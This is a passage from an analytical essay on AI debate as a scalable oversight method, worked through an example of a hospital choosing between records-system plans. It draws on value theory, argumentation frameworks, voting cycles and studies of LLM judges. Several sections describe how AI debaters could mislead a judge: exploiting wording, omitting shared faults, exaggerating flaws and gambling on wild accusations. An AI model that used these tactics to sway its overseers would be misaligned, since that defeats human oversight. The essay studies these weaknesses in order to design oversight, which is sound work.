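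Bob may object that those hospitals were smaller, or that they switched in a hurry because their old systems were failing. The dispute is then about which hospitals are comparable, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts can disagree about how relevant a piece of evidence is. The judge is still better off than if she had only a prediction, because she can look up each hospital's size, staffing and software.

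AI models may be able to learn from a much wider range of cases. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models descriptions of economics trials registered in advance and compared their forecasts with 3,068 results from 39 papers. The errors were small, and the models' stated ranges contained the true result about as often as they should. The ranges were also wider for effects that were harder to predict. This is encouraging because the models were forecasting what an intervention changes, which is what the hospital wants to know about Plan A. But the hospital has to plan for one weekend, and a trial usually measures an average effect over many participants.

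*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found that language models systematically misjudged the effects of policies when the true result was counter-intuitive, which is when the hospital would need them most. Realistic detail is also a poor guide to whether a simulation estimates effects accurately. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment with 11 interventions. Simulations that reproduced individual answers about equally well differed in how accurately they estimated the interventions' effects, and adjusting a simulation to make its answers more realistic could make its estimates worse. So Alice can't show how nurses would respond to Plan A just by presenting a lifelike simulation of them on a Sunday night.

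A judge can, however, rerun a simulation. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on how history would have differed if someone had acted otherwise. Because nobody can rerun history, it tested forecasting methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did something similar in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using AI forecasters and the strategy game Freeciv. They copied a saved game, made one change, such as giving a civilization 500 gold, and played on to see what happened. They also suggest running the same starting position many times and scoring forecasts against how often each outcome occurs. A judge could use such a simulator to repeat a disputed step as the theorem requires.

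Lee and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer plans that the hospital can check early. The average error in forecasts of quantities such as the number of cities was nearly five times as large for forecasts 210 turns ahead as for those 30 turns ahead. The forecasts gave each treasury a one-in-ten chance of ending up below a certain level, but at the longest horizons about half did, so the forecasts badly underestimated the risk of financial trouble. Lee and colleagues caution that Freeciv is a simplified world with rule-based opponents. If the hospital built its own simulator, the debaters would still have to argue about whether real staff behave like the simulated ones.

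### Pilots and reversible stages

A pilot gives the hospital real results from its own staff. The hospital could switch two wards in one weekend, as in Plan A, and two others gradually, as in Plan B. It should assign the wards by lot so that the keenest managers don't all test the same plan. It will then have seen a little of what each plan does, including the one it later rejects. Choosing a whole plan at random also produces results for an option the hospital might not otherwise try, but in a pilot a bad plan would disrupt two wards instead of forty.

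Small pilots can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the hospital tries the weekend switch in ten wards and nothing goes wrong. If each ward had an independent 5 percent chance of failure, ten wards would still switch without a failure 60 percent of the time, but all forty would do so only 13 percent of the time. Some problems also appear only at full scale, such as staff from forty wards calling the same help desk on Monday morning. Plan A differs from Plan B in switching every ward at once, so a pilot provides the least evidence about the debaters' main disagreement.

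The hospital can learn more by starting the plan in a form it can undo. It could switch six wards, keep the old system running alongside the new one for a month, and continue only if medication charts stay available. Then the debaters can argue about something the hospital will soon observe. Suppose Alice puts the risk of failure at 5 percent per ward and Bob at 30 percent. If two of the six wards fail, that result is about eleven times as likely on Bob's figure as on Alice's. A judge who thought the two figures equally likely before the trial should then be about 91 percent confident in Bob's.

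The debaters should agree in advance on what counts as a failure. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes how forecasters whose predictions have failed claim that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Without an agreed definition, Bob could describe every brief delay as a near disaster, and Alice could dismiss two failed wards as normal start-up problems.

Staging also changes the plan. A weekend switch that starts with six wards and keeps the old system for a month is already partly Plan B, with some of Plan B's cost. If the hospital prefers whatever it can try in stages, it has given Plan B an advantage before the debate starts. The stage also becomes harder to undo every day, as staff enter records that exist only in the new system, so the debaters need to settle how long the hospital could still turn back. Erasing the old system can't be made reversible. The hospital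 can test the transfer on a copy and ask how other hospitals fared, but it must still predict whether anyone will need the erased records.

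## Whether value conflicts leave a judge anything to get right

Suppose the pilots have gone well, and everyone at the hospital now accepts the same forecasts for the weekend switch and the gradual one.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious medication errors | 30 | 10 |
| Cost | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Months until every ward has switched | 0 | 12 |

Everyone also agrees that finishing a month sooner is worth $25,000. At that rate, Plan B costs an extra $800,000, counting the delay, and prevents 20 errors. It is the better plan only if preventing one error is worth more than $40,000. Whether a judge can get this choice wrong depends on who decides what preventing an error is worth and whether they have settled on a value.

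### A judge with settled weights

Suppose the head nurse decides alone and, after careful thought, values preventing an error at $50,000. With everything counted in money, Plan A costs $3.5 million by her standards and Plan B costs $3.3 million, so Plan B is the right plan for her.

She could still choose wrongly, because a real decision would involve hundreds of rows instead of three. Alice, arguing for Plan A, might claim that it will cause only 24 errors, which would cut its total to $3.2 million and make Plan A look better than Plan B. Bob needs to challenge only that row. Irving and colleagues think that challenging one part of a summary this way works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are not sure it works otherwise.

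People's values often don't simply add up. The nurse may be willing to put up with tired staff, or with losing the old system as a fallback, but not with both at once. A summary that weighed the two separately could pass a check on every row and still recommend the wrong plan. Bob could object that it has no row for the combination, but twenty considerations have 190 pairs, and he would have to know which pair mattered. So if the weights are settled, there is a correct verdict, but a short debate may not lead the judge to it.

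### A judge whose weights move

Few people know what they would pay to prevent a medication error. A nurse might agree to spend $800,000 to prevent 20 errors but refuse to spend it on lowering each patient's risk by 0.04 percentage points, although in a hospital with 50,000 patients the two are the same. A debater who knew this could win by choosing the wording. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expected such effects and suggested that asking people which option they prefer may be less accurate than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument.

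Debate can help here because the opponent can show the judge the other wording. If the judge then settles on a figure and keeps to it however the question is worded, it is reasonable to call her verdict correct. Irving and colleagues propose checking this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. If each new statement still changes her mind at the end, the debate isn't working.

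Perhaps she never narrows her figure beyond a range, say from $30,000 to $60,000. She may still have something to get right. If Plan B cost only $2.2 million, it would be better at every figure in her range, and a judge who chose Plan A would be making a mistake. But at the forecast cost of $2.5 million, Plan A is better by $200,000 at the bottom of the range, and Plan B is better by $400,000 at the top. Philosophers disagree about what is true in a case like this.

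### Neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces this argument to the 1950s. Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument and sets it out step by step in *Hard Choices* (2017). She insists on specifying what the options are being compared on, which here is the good of the hospital.

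1. The nurse judges that neither Plan A nor Plan B is better for the hospital.
2. Plan A+ is Plan A with an extra technician on call on Monday. It is better than Plan A.
3. She judges that Plan A+ is still not better than Plan B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Plan A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.
5. Plan A is therefore not better than Plan B, not worse, and not equally good.

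This can't happen to a judge with exact weights. If she valued an error at $40,000, the plans would tie and the technician would break the tie. Debaters can therefore use the argument to test why a choice is hard. If a trivial improvement to one plan changes the judge's verdict, the plans were nearly tied. If it doesn't, the choice is hard for some other reason.

The nurse may simply not know enough. *Hard Choices* argues against this kind of explanation with an example about dessert. Someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie may find neither tastier, even after adding whipped cream to the pie. People have authority over what tastes better to them, so they aren't missing any information. But what is good for a hospital doesn't depend on the nurse's taste. For choices like hers, Chang relies on people being certain enough to act, and grants that this certainty is harder to reach when more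 is at stake. Ignorance is therefore a more plausible explanation for the records system than for dessert, and more debate might remedy it.

Even if Kock is right that safety and money have no common measure, one plan may still be better than another. The ancient Greeks had no number for the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, but they could see that the diagonal was longer. The lack of a common measure therefore doesn't explain why it is hard to judge between plans.

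If the nurse is neither ignorant nor nearly indifferent, Raz would call the plans incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. John Broome would say that "better" is vague here, as "tall" is for a man of middling height, so it is neither true nor false that Plan B is better. Chang thinks the plans are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Applied to the hospital, the argument for parity starts with a version of Plan A that loses enough extra hours of records to be plainly worse than Plan B, and is therefore comparable with it. Restoring those records one hour at a time leads back to the original Plan A. A single hour surely can't turn comparable plans into incomparable ones, so the original must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument probably exploits a vague word, much like the argument that a heap of sand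 remains a heap because removing one grain never makes a difference.

In another proposal, Joshua Gert gives each option a range of values and counts one option as better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, rejects this model, and the hospital example gives one reason to reject it. By the nurse's standards, Plan A costs between $2.9 million and $3.8 million. If the technician is worth $10,000 more than the shift costs, Plan A+ has almost the same range, so Gert's rule wouldn't even count it as better than Plan A. She should instead compare the plans at each figure. Plan A+ beats Plan A at every figure, while Plan A beats Plan B at some figures and loses to it at others.

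On Raz's view and on Chang's, "Plan A is better" and "Plan B is better" are both false. Soundness would then require that each claim can be beaten, but if each debater defends one of the plans, one of them has to win. On Broome's view neither claim is true or false, so the guarantees don't apply. On all three views, a judge who has to pick a winner will reward whichever debater persuades her, and training will reinforce whatever persuaded her.

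Chang's remedy is for AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, who can rationally pick either option and commit to it. Her reason, given in the Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), is that forcing a ranking on such options is itself "a kind of value distortion". In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Wang argues that agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify these cases, and that keeping a person involved isn't a sufficient safeguard in many settings. In a debate, however, an opponent has a reason to point out a hard choice if doing so can win the debate.

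### Winning by showing that there is no answer

Irving and colleagues would let Alice win by arguing that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. Bob can try to defeat her by naming an advantage of Bali, but Alice still wins if she can name an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't weigh against it. In the hospital, Bob might cite Plan B's 20 fewer errors. Alice would reply that Plan A saves a year and half a million dollars, and if the nurse can't weigh these against the errors, Alice wins. If Alice could say only that Plan A lets the staff keep their old passwords, the nurse could easily weigh that against the errors, and Bob would win.

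Irving and colleagues call this admitting ignorance. If Chang is right, it is sometimes a claim to know that neither plan is better. That claim can be true or false, so designers could treat it as a third answer and ask for the usual guarantees that an honest debater can win with it when it is true and defeat it when it is false. The small-improvement test gives the judge some evidence about whether the claim is true.

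Rewarding this answer too generously would make debate useless, because debaters would always argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Irving and colleagues expect operators to notice this. They are less confident that anyone would notice the opposite failure, in which Alice ought to admit there is no answer but Bob can't win by pointing that out. Plans make the first failure more likely, because almost any plan worth debating has some advantage its rivals lack.

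### Several people and one decision

Now suppose the nurse values an error at $60,000 and the finance director values it at $30,000, and both valuations are settled. Plan B is right by the nurse's standards and Plan A by the director's. "Which plan is better for the hospital?" has a correct answer only if the hospital has an accepted way to combine their views, such as a board vote or a shared norm. Irving and Askell give an example of such a norm in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. In a game where one player trusts another with money, the norm for how much to return may differ between communities, and researchers can find it by asking community members. If the hospital has no accepted way to combine the two views, critics can still look for conclusions that both the nurse and the director must accept.

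In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, the computer scientist Bench-Capon (2003) worked out how to find them. A framework consists of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, and the value each argument promotes. An audience is a ranking of the values. As in the car insurance example, an attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Facts outrank every value for every audience, because denying them is wishful thinking. The procedure for finding what an audience accepts starts with the arguments that face no successful attack, removes everything they defeat, and repeats with what is left.

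In the hospital's framework below, the supplier has announced that it will stop repairing the old system in June. The arguments for the three plans attack one another because the hospital can adopt only one.

| Argument | Value | Attacks | If safety ranks above speed | If speed ranks above safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adopt Plan A, because every ward will have the new system by Monday | Speed | 2, 3 | Rejected | Accepted |
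| 2. Adopt Plan B, because the old system stays as a fallback | Safety | 1, 3 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 3. Adopt Plan C, because patching the old system is cheapest | Cost | 1, 2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4. Nobody will repair the old system after June | Fact | 3 | Accepted | Accepted |

Three values have six possible rankings, but the position of cost makes no difference here. For example, someone who ranks cost first, speed second and safety last still has to give up the cheapest plan. Nothing attacks argument 4, so they accept it and reject argument 3. Arguments 1 and 2 remain, and because this person ranks speed above safety, only the attack on argument 2 succeeds, which leaves them with Plan A.

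Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if only some do, and indefensible if none do. Critics can make a plan indefensible without a decisive fact by attacking it in terms of the value its supporters appeal to. For example, if supporters want to patch a system to save money, critics can object that five years of patches would cost more than a new system. No ranking of values can block this objection, because both sides are arguing about cost.

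Proposers can use the same method. Bench-Capon discusses Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. If someone objects that Hal violated Carla's property rights, replying that life matters more than property convinces only people who already think so. But if Hal pays Carla back, he addresses the property objection itself, and every audience can accept that he was justified. Similarly, someone who wants Plan A should answer the worry about intensive care by offering printed medication charts, not by praising the plan for finishing by Monday.

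The choice between Plans A and B still depends on how one ranks speed and safety. Supporters of each plan could keep listing the advantages of speed or safety without giving the other side a reason to change its mind. So a critic can rule out some plans for everyone, but argument alone may not settle the choice among the rest.

Rankings are also much cruder than weights. Someone who ranks safety above cost must let any argument from safety withstand any objection from cost, however small the benefit and large the bill. That doesn't describe the nurse, who would pay $60,000 to prevent an error but not $10 million. Bench-Capon also gives each argument a single value, a restriction that *Preference-based argumentation* removes. Critics should rule out a plan only for a fault that everyone recognises, not because nobody puts it first. Otherwise they would reject the three-stage switch that was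 everyone's second choice.

Facts must be established before they can rule anything out. If a supporter of Plan C claims that the supplier will keep making repairs, two factual arguments attack each other, and no ranking of values can decide between them. The supporter can then keep Plan C by believing the argument that favors it. Bench-Capon recommends settling such factual disputes first.

### Facts for the critics, weights for the people

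This suggests a division of labour in which critics argue about facts and people set the weights. The debate would then end in a conditional verdict, such as "Plan B is better if preventing an error is worth more than $40,000". Once the price of delay is agreed, whether that verdict is correct is close to a question with a fixed answer. The nurse and the finance director can both accept it while preferring different plans, and they can see from it exactly what they disagree about.

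But critics bring in values when they choose what to mention. For example, the hospital's table has no row for nurses who resign after months of entering everything twice, and somebody decided which medication errors count as serious. Bench-Capon's method starts after such decisions, because it assumes that everyone agrees on which arguments to consider and which arguments attack which others. Chaïm Perelman, the philosopher whose work Bench-Capon builds on, wrote that people making decisions can disagree about things including the "interpretation and characterisation of facts".

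Debate could make this worse because it follows only one line of argument, and that line may shape the judge's weights if she is still working them out. She might value an error at $60,000 after an afternoon on drug allergies, but at $30,000 after an afternoon on budget cuts.

The best reply is that debaters can also challenge the selection. If Alice leaves out the resignations, Bob can add a row for them, and how many nurses will resign is a factual question. A judge can use the conditional verdict to see how much the new row matters. If resignations would add $200,000 to the cost of Plan B, the threshold rises from $40,000 to $50,000. The nurse, whose figure is $60,000, still prefers Plan B, so the omission did not affect her choice. The hospital can also have the nurses and the finance department each appoint a critic, and ask people to list their criteria before they see which plan each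 criterion favours.

This reply works for omissions that somebody notices and cares enough to raise. The list still won't be neutral, because people can always add rows and somebody has to decide when to stop. Even so, the division of labour is worth having, as long as people can question the critics' choice of facts as well as set the weights.

### Disagreement as noise

The debate theorem for uncertain processes appears to offer another way to handle conflicting values, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the judgement oracle's replies vary at random. Suppose the procedure M sends the oracle one question, whether preventing 20 errors is worth $800,000. The completeness guarantee covers an honest Alice who defends "yes" if 70 percent of the hospital's staff would give that answer, but the theorem guarantees nothing if only 55 percent would.

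In both cases the theorem treats the minority's replies as noise, which makes sense if the minority misread the table but not if they value errors differently. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as a remedy for bias, and Irving and Askell add that voting improves judgements that are slightly good and worsens those that are slightly bad. When people differ only in their values, a vote strengthens whichever side is larger. With 1,001 randomly chosen raters, a view held by 55 percent of the staff would win 99.9 percent of the time, so the verdict would look very reliable even though it showed only which view was more common.

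Breaking the decision into parts can distort it further. Suppose the hospital should adopt Plan B only if the extra safety is worth the money and a year of double entry is fair to the staff. The theorem assumes each reply is independent of the others, so a single debate may take one answer from the nurse and the next from the finance director.

| | Worth the money? | Fair to the staff? | Adopt Plan B? |
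|---|---|---|---|
| Head nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Finance director | No | Yes | No |
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three people say yes to each part, but only one of them would adopt the plan. If M draws a random person's reply to each question, it returns yes 44 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3). If it takes a majority vote on each question, it always returns yes. This can happen even if nobody lies or makes a mistake and the debaters report M's result accurately. The hospital can avoid this by holding a separate debate for each person, in which that person answers every question. Completeness and soundness then apply to each person's own answers, provided those answers are stable. The hospital still needs a rule for combining the verdicts.

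The error-tolerant debate proposed in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* would treat a contested value more cautiously, because it lets Bob rewrite some of the oracle's replies. If he may rewrite one reply in a hundred, and Alice's 400-line case for Plan B depends on one question, whether an error is worth more than $40,000, he can rewrite that reply and win. He can defeat the case for Plan A the same way. A plan that is acceptable on either answer would survive, like an argument that every audience accepts. But Bob can just as easily rewrite a reply that nobody disputes, so the rule would also reject a good plan that depends on one well-established fact.

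## What changes when plans are judged against each other

Even after a judge has decided how much each criterion matters, she may have hundreds of plans to choose from. Irving and colleagues argue that she needs to compare only two of them. In their vacation example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, propose destinations. Alice can win only by naming the best destination, because Bob would otherwise name a better one. With 1,000 destinations, the judge would make 999 comparisons in a knockout tournament but only one in this debate, because the debaters do the searching.

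The argument assumes that the judge can rank any two destinations, which rules out the incomparable options discussed above. It also assumes that her ranking has no cycle at the top. Alice is safe as long as one destination beats each of the others, even if some of the losers form a cycle. Voting theorists call such a destination a Condorcet winner.

### A game the second speaker always wins

None of the hospital's plans is a Condorcet winner if the judge prefers whichever plan is better on more criteria, because A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If Alice opens with A, Bob answers with C, and he likewise answers B with A and C with B. Alice loses whichever plan she opens with, so training gives her no reason to prefer one to another. Yet the operators would use her opening as the answer once training was over.

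Irving and colleagues considered whether speaking first or second might be an advantage. One of their remedies is to hold a second debate with the order reversed, but here each debater would win once. Another is to have both debaters speak at the same time, which turns the game into rock, paper, scissors.

Suppose a debater names the three plans with probabilities a, b and c. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The opponent's expected score is then

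- b − c for naming Plan A,
- c − a for naming Plan B,
- a − b for naming Plan C.

These scores add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can gain by naming that plan. In equilibrium they must all be zero, so a, b and c are equal. Two perfect debaters would each name each plan a third of the time, and a win would be no evidence of the plan's merits.

Training might not even settle there, because a system that learned to beat its latest opponent could move from A to C to B and back to A. Irving and colleagues mention keeping a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training as a partial remedy for another kind of cycle.

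### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists have studied the same equilibrium since the 1960s and call it a maximal lottery. A lottery gives each option a probability of being chosen. It is maximal if no other lottery would beat it on average in head-to-head votes, counting the size of each majority. If one option beats every other head-to-head (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty.

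The hospital's criteria work like three voters, but real votes can have unequal margins. Suppose that of 100 staff, 30 rank the plans A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and 30 rank them C, A, B. Plan A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 30. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each plan a chance proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so A and B each get a 40 percent chance and C gets 20 percent. If a debate records only wins and losses, its equilibrium gives each plan a one-third chance regardless of the margins.

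AI developers have recently taken up the idea. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, gives every answer a single score. If people's choices form a cycle, the scores come out nearly equal, and which answer the model favours is a matter of chance. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced in 2023, instead looks for the policy whose answers are most likely to be preferred over those of its strongest rival. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method reproduces a maximal lottery. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such training can settle on a single answer only if that answer beats all the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey by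 Halpern, Micha and colleagues, reports that under a standard model of how people choose, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of welfare than this one.

A lottery makes sense for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, because different users can get different answers, but the hospital will replace its records system only once. Drawing a plan at random would supply the randomness that Chen and colleagues need to keep forecasters honest, but it would give the board no reason to believe in the chosen plan. The hospital would do better to treat an evenly spread lottery as a warning that counting criteria has discarded too much information. A judge who gives each plan a total, as the head nurse did when she priced a medication error at $50,000, can't produce a cycle, because one number can't be both larger and smaller than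 another.

Some sets of plans produce no cycles even when the criteria aren't weighted. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies rankings of AI models in which measures such as accuracy and speed are treated as voters. It shows that majority comparisons are consistent if the options can be placed along a line so that, on each criterion, options rank lower the further they are from a single best point. Plans that differ only in how many months the switch takes might satisfy this condition. The hospital's three plans can't, because each is worst on some criterion, and the middle plan on a line would never be worst. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles of this kind in 51 of the 57 subjects covered by a widely used set of tests.

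### Cycles in AI judges

AI judges also produce cycles when they compare answers two at a time, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models compare answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4 to 8.5 percent of instructions, most often when the three systems being compared were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from coin tosses, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers, the rates were 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

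Cycle rates can be much lower. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a judging model called JEV compared every pair among 80 responses and produced cycles in 639 of 82,160 triples, or 0.8 percent. Reversing the order of two statements changed JEV's verdict 37 percent of the time when it was least confident, but never when it gave its choice a probability above 0.95.

Most of these models are well behind the best current ones, so current judges may be more consistent. But even a low rate of cycles can cause trouble when there are many plans. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked three small models which of two homeless households should get help first, and which of two emergency patients. A common model of random error predicts that the share of triples that form cycles will shrink quickly as the list grows, because most pairs will be far apart and easy to judge, but the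 share stayed roughly constant. At a constant 5 percent, ten plans, which form 120 triples, would contain about six cycles. The two-round argument would then hold only if one plan still beat all the others.

Noise doesn't seem to explain all the cycles either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of options, varying the wording and the order. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. In nearly every test, a single ranking with random errors could not account for the choices. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted them better, as if the model switched between sets of values.

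Chawla and colleagues found similar inconsistencies when they asked which of two cities had more people, so a cycle doesn't prove that a question has no correct answer. At least one of the three verdicts about population must be wrong, and a debater can win by showing which. But all three verdicts about the hospital's plans may correctly identify which plan is better on more criteria, in which case there is no mistake to expose.

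### What a flaw proves

The rule that a debater wins by exposing one flaw suits proofs, where one false step invalidates the argument, but a flawed plan can still be the best option. Suppose Plan X is worth 80 points to the hospital before anyone looks for problems, and a critic finds a real problem that lowers its value by 15. Plan X is still worth 65, more than Plan Y's 50. Under the one-flaw rule, the critic wins and the hospital gets the worse plan. To decide correctly, the judge has to know how large the flaw is, how far ahead Plan X was, and what is wrong with Plan Y. The critic benefits from describing only Plan X's problems. Everything she says may be true, so the judge can't rely on lies being hard to defend.

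In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) calculated how often this kind of selection can lead a listener to the wrong choice. In their model, the listener chooses between two actions on the basis of five equally important aspects, and the right action is the one that more aspects favour. Each debater knows which action each aspect favours, but he can mention only the aspects that favour his own side, and he cannot lie. There are 32 possible combinations, and the listener has time to hear only two arguments. For each form of debate, the table shows how many of the 32 combinations the listener gets wrong under the best possible rule.

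| Form of debate | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters present one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One debater presents an argument and the other replies | 3 |

The best rule for the third form is odd because an argument and the reply that defeats it don't have to be on related subjects. If the aspects were safety, cost, speed, workload and privacy, only an argument from cost could defeat one from safety, and only an argument from workload could defeat one from speed. The rule works because when a debater can't give the required reply, the judge learns that the aspect it would have come from is against him. A judge who only counted arguments would hear one from each side and learn very little.

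People treat some replies as stronger than others for no obvious reason. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to rebut a report that one television channel had the better programmes on Tuesday. The students could cite a report about Wednesday or an equally good one about Thursday, and 69 percent chose Wednesday. However, a real judge's habits are unlikely to match the best rule, and real criteria are rarely equal in weight. The judge in the model makes mistakes because the debate is kept short, and could avoid them all by asking one debater to present three arguments for that debater's side, since three out of five is a majority.

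### Changing the rules

Irving and colleagues' idea of having debaters state their confidence in each point extends naturally to plans. A critic would have to say, for example, that a flaw takes 15 points off Plan X's score, and the other debater could defeat her only by showing that she had exaggerated. This tells the judge how large each flaw is supposed to be, but it requires a common scale for safety and money. Small exaggerations can also add up. If a critic lists 20 flaws and overstates each by one point, she can overturn a lead of 15, although correcting any one of them would change the total by only one.

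The hospital could also require each critic to name the plan she would adopt instead and to apply her objection to that plan too. If both plans use the same new software, the objection that it might crash wouldn't favor either one. This requirement roughly doubles the length of the debate, and it leaves a critic with nothing to say if she thinks every plan on the list is dangerous.

Another change concerns how debaters are rewarded. Irving and colleagues point out that a losing debater has a reason to take risks if only winning counts, because a heavy defeat is then no worse than a narrow one. Suppose the debater defending Plan Y is 15 points behind. He might try a wild accusation that has a 10 percent chance of taking 30 points off Plan X and a 90 percent chance of losing Y 10 points when the opponent exposes it. If only winning counts, the accusation raises his chances from zero to 10 percent.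 If the judge awards points by margin, he loses six points on average by making it, so he does better to keep quiet. But scoring by margin requires the judge to decide how much better one plan is, which is harder than picking a winner.

Irving and colleagues would also have the judge punish misleading statements that the other debater exposes, even if the verdict then no longer answers the original question. Punishing omissions in the same way would discourage one-sided criticism, but Plan X could then lose because its advocate hid something, even if X was still the better plan. That is acceptable in training, which aims to change how debaters behave, but the hospital shouldn't adopt Plan Y because of such a verdict.

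### Better than the alternative, but good enough?

Even a perfect verdict between two plans shows only which is better. A plan worth 30 beats a plan worth 20 by the same margin as a plan worth 80 beats one worth 70. A zero-sum debate also discourages debaters from mentioning faults that the plans share. If Plans A and B both depend on a supplier that is close to bankruptcy, neither debater gains by saying so, because the news hurts both plans equally, and the board could read an excellent debate without learning about the supplier.

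If "do nothing" is an option, a debater can win by arguing for it and pointing out faults that all the other plans share, so someone has a reason to raise them. A bad plan may still be chosen. Suppose that leaving the old system alone, without even patching it, fits into the earlier rankings as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | B | C | Nothing | A |
| Cost | Nothing | C | A | B |
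| Speed | A | B | C | Nothing |

Doing nothing beats Plan A on two of the three criteria, safety and cost, but loses to both B and C. In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the debaters never name doing nothing, and they still name each of the three plans a third of the time, so the hospital would have a one-in-three chance of getting Plan A. To prevent this, the hospital has to compare every plan with doing nothing before the debate and drop any plan that loses. This removes Plan A and ends the cycle, since B beats C.

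This makes the choice of test very important. In the original cycle, only A beats B, only B beats C, and only C beats A, so choosing one of the plans as the standard of comparison also decides the winner. Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this among AI models, whose rankings changed depending on which model was the baseline. "Do nothing" is easier to justify than most baselines because it describes what happens if the board rejects everything. But people can describe it in more than one way, for example with or without emergency repairs, and its consequences need forecasting like those of any other plan. It may also be easy to beat when the old system is failing.

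An absolute threshold sets a higher standard than a comparison between plans. The hospital could refuse any plan that it expects to cause more than 20 serious medication errors or to cost more than $3 million. On the earlier forecasts, Plan B passes with 10 errors and a cost of $2.5 million, and Plan A fails with 30 errors. Whether a plan meets the threshold is closer to a question with a fixed answer. Debaters can argue about one plan without mentioning the others, so faults that the plans share matter again.

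Thresholds also have drawbacks. A plan with 21 errors would fail even if it saved a million dollars. If several plans passed, the hospital would still have to compare them. If every plan failed and so did doing nothing, the board would know that none of these options was acceptable but still not know what to do.

Judges may also be worse at scoring plans separately than at comparing them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that AI judges' comparisons tend to be more stable and closer to human judgement than their absolute scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that give one answer the higher score and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that scoring produced far fewer cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, than pairwise ranking did. Asking the pairwise judges to reason step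 by step made them more accurate but produced more cycles. A hospital can use scores to rule out unacceptable plans and comparisons to choose among the rest, and look more closely wherever the two disagree.

### One at a time or side by side

People, too, can reverse their verdict when they see a second option. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what they would pay for one or both of two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary tended to offer more.

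Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Seeing the other dictionary makes the number of entries easier to judge. The same happened with two programmers, one with better grades and the other with much more experience in an obscure programming language. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one a higher salary, while students who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with better grades. In a later experiment, Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one set of dishes, those shown 24 intact pieces rated their set higher than those shown the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

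Plan B could suffer in the same way. Few board members know whether 10 serious medication errors is a good result for a change of records system, but they can easily picture a year of entering everything twice. In a debate about Plan B alone, its critic would therefore find the double entry easy to attack. The 10 errors would look much better next to Plan A's 30. Hsee advises job candidates and manufacturers to seek comparison if their strengths are hard to judge alone, and to avoid it if their weaknesses are. A proposer that could choose the debate format could do the same, so the hospital should fix the format before it sees the plans.

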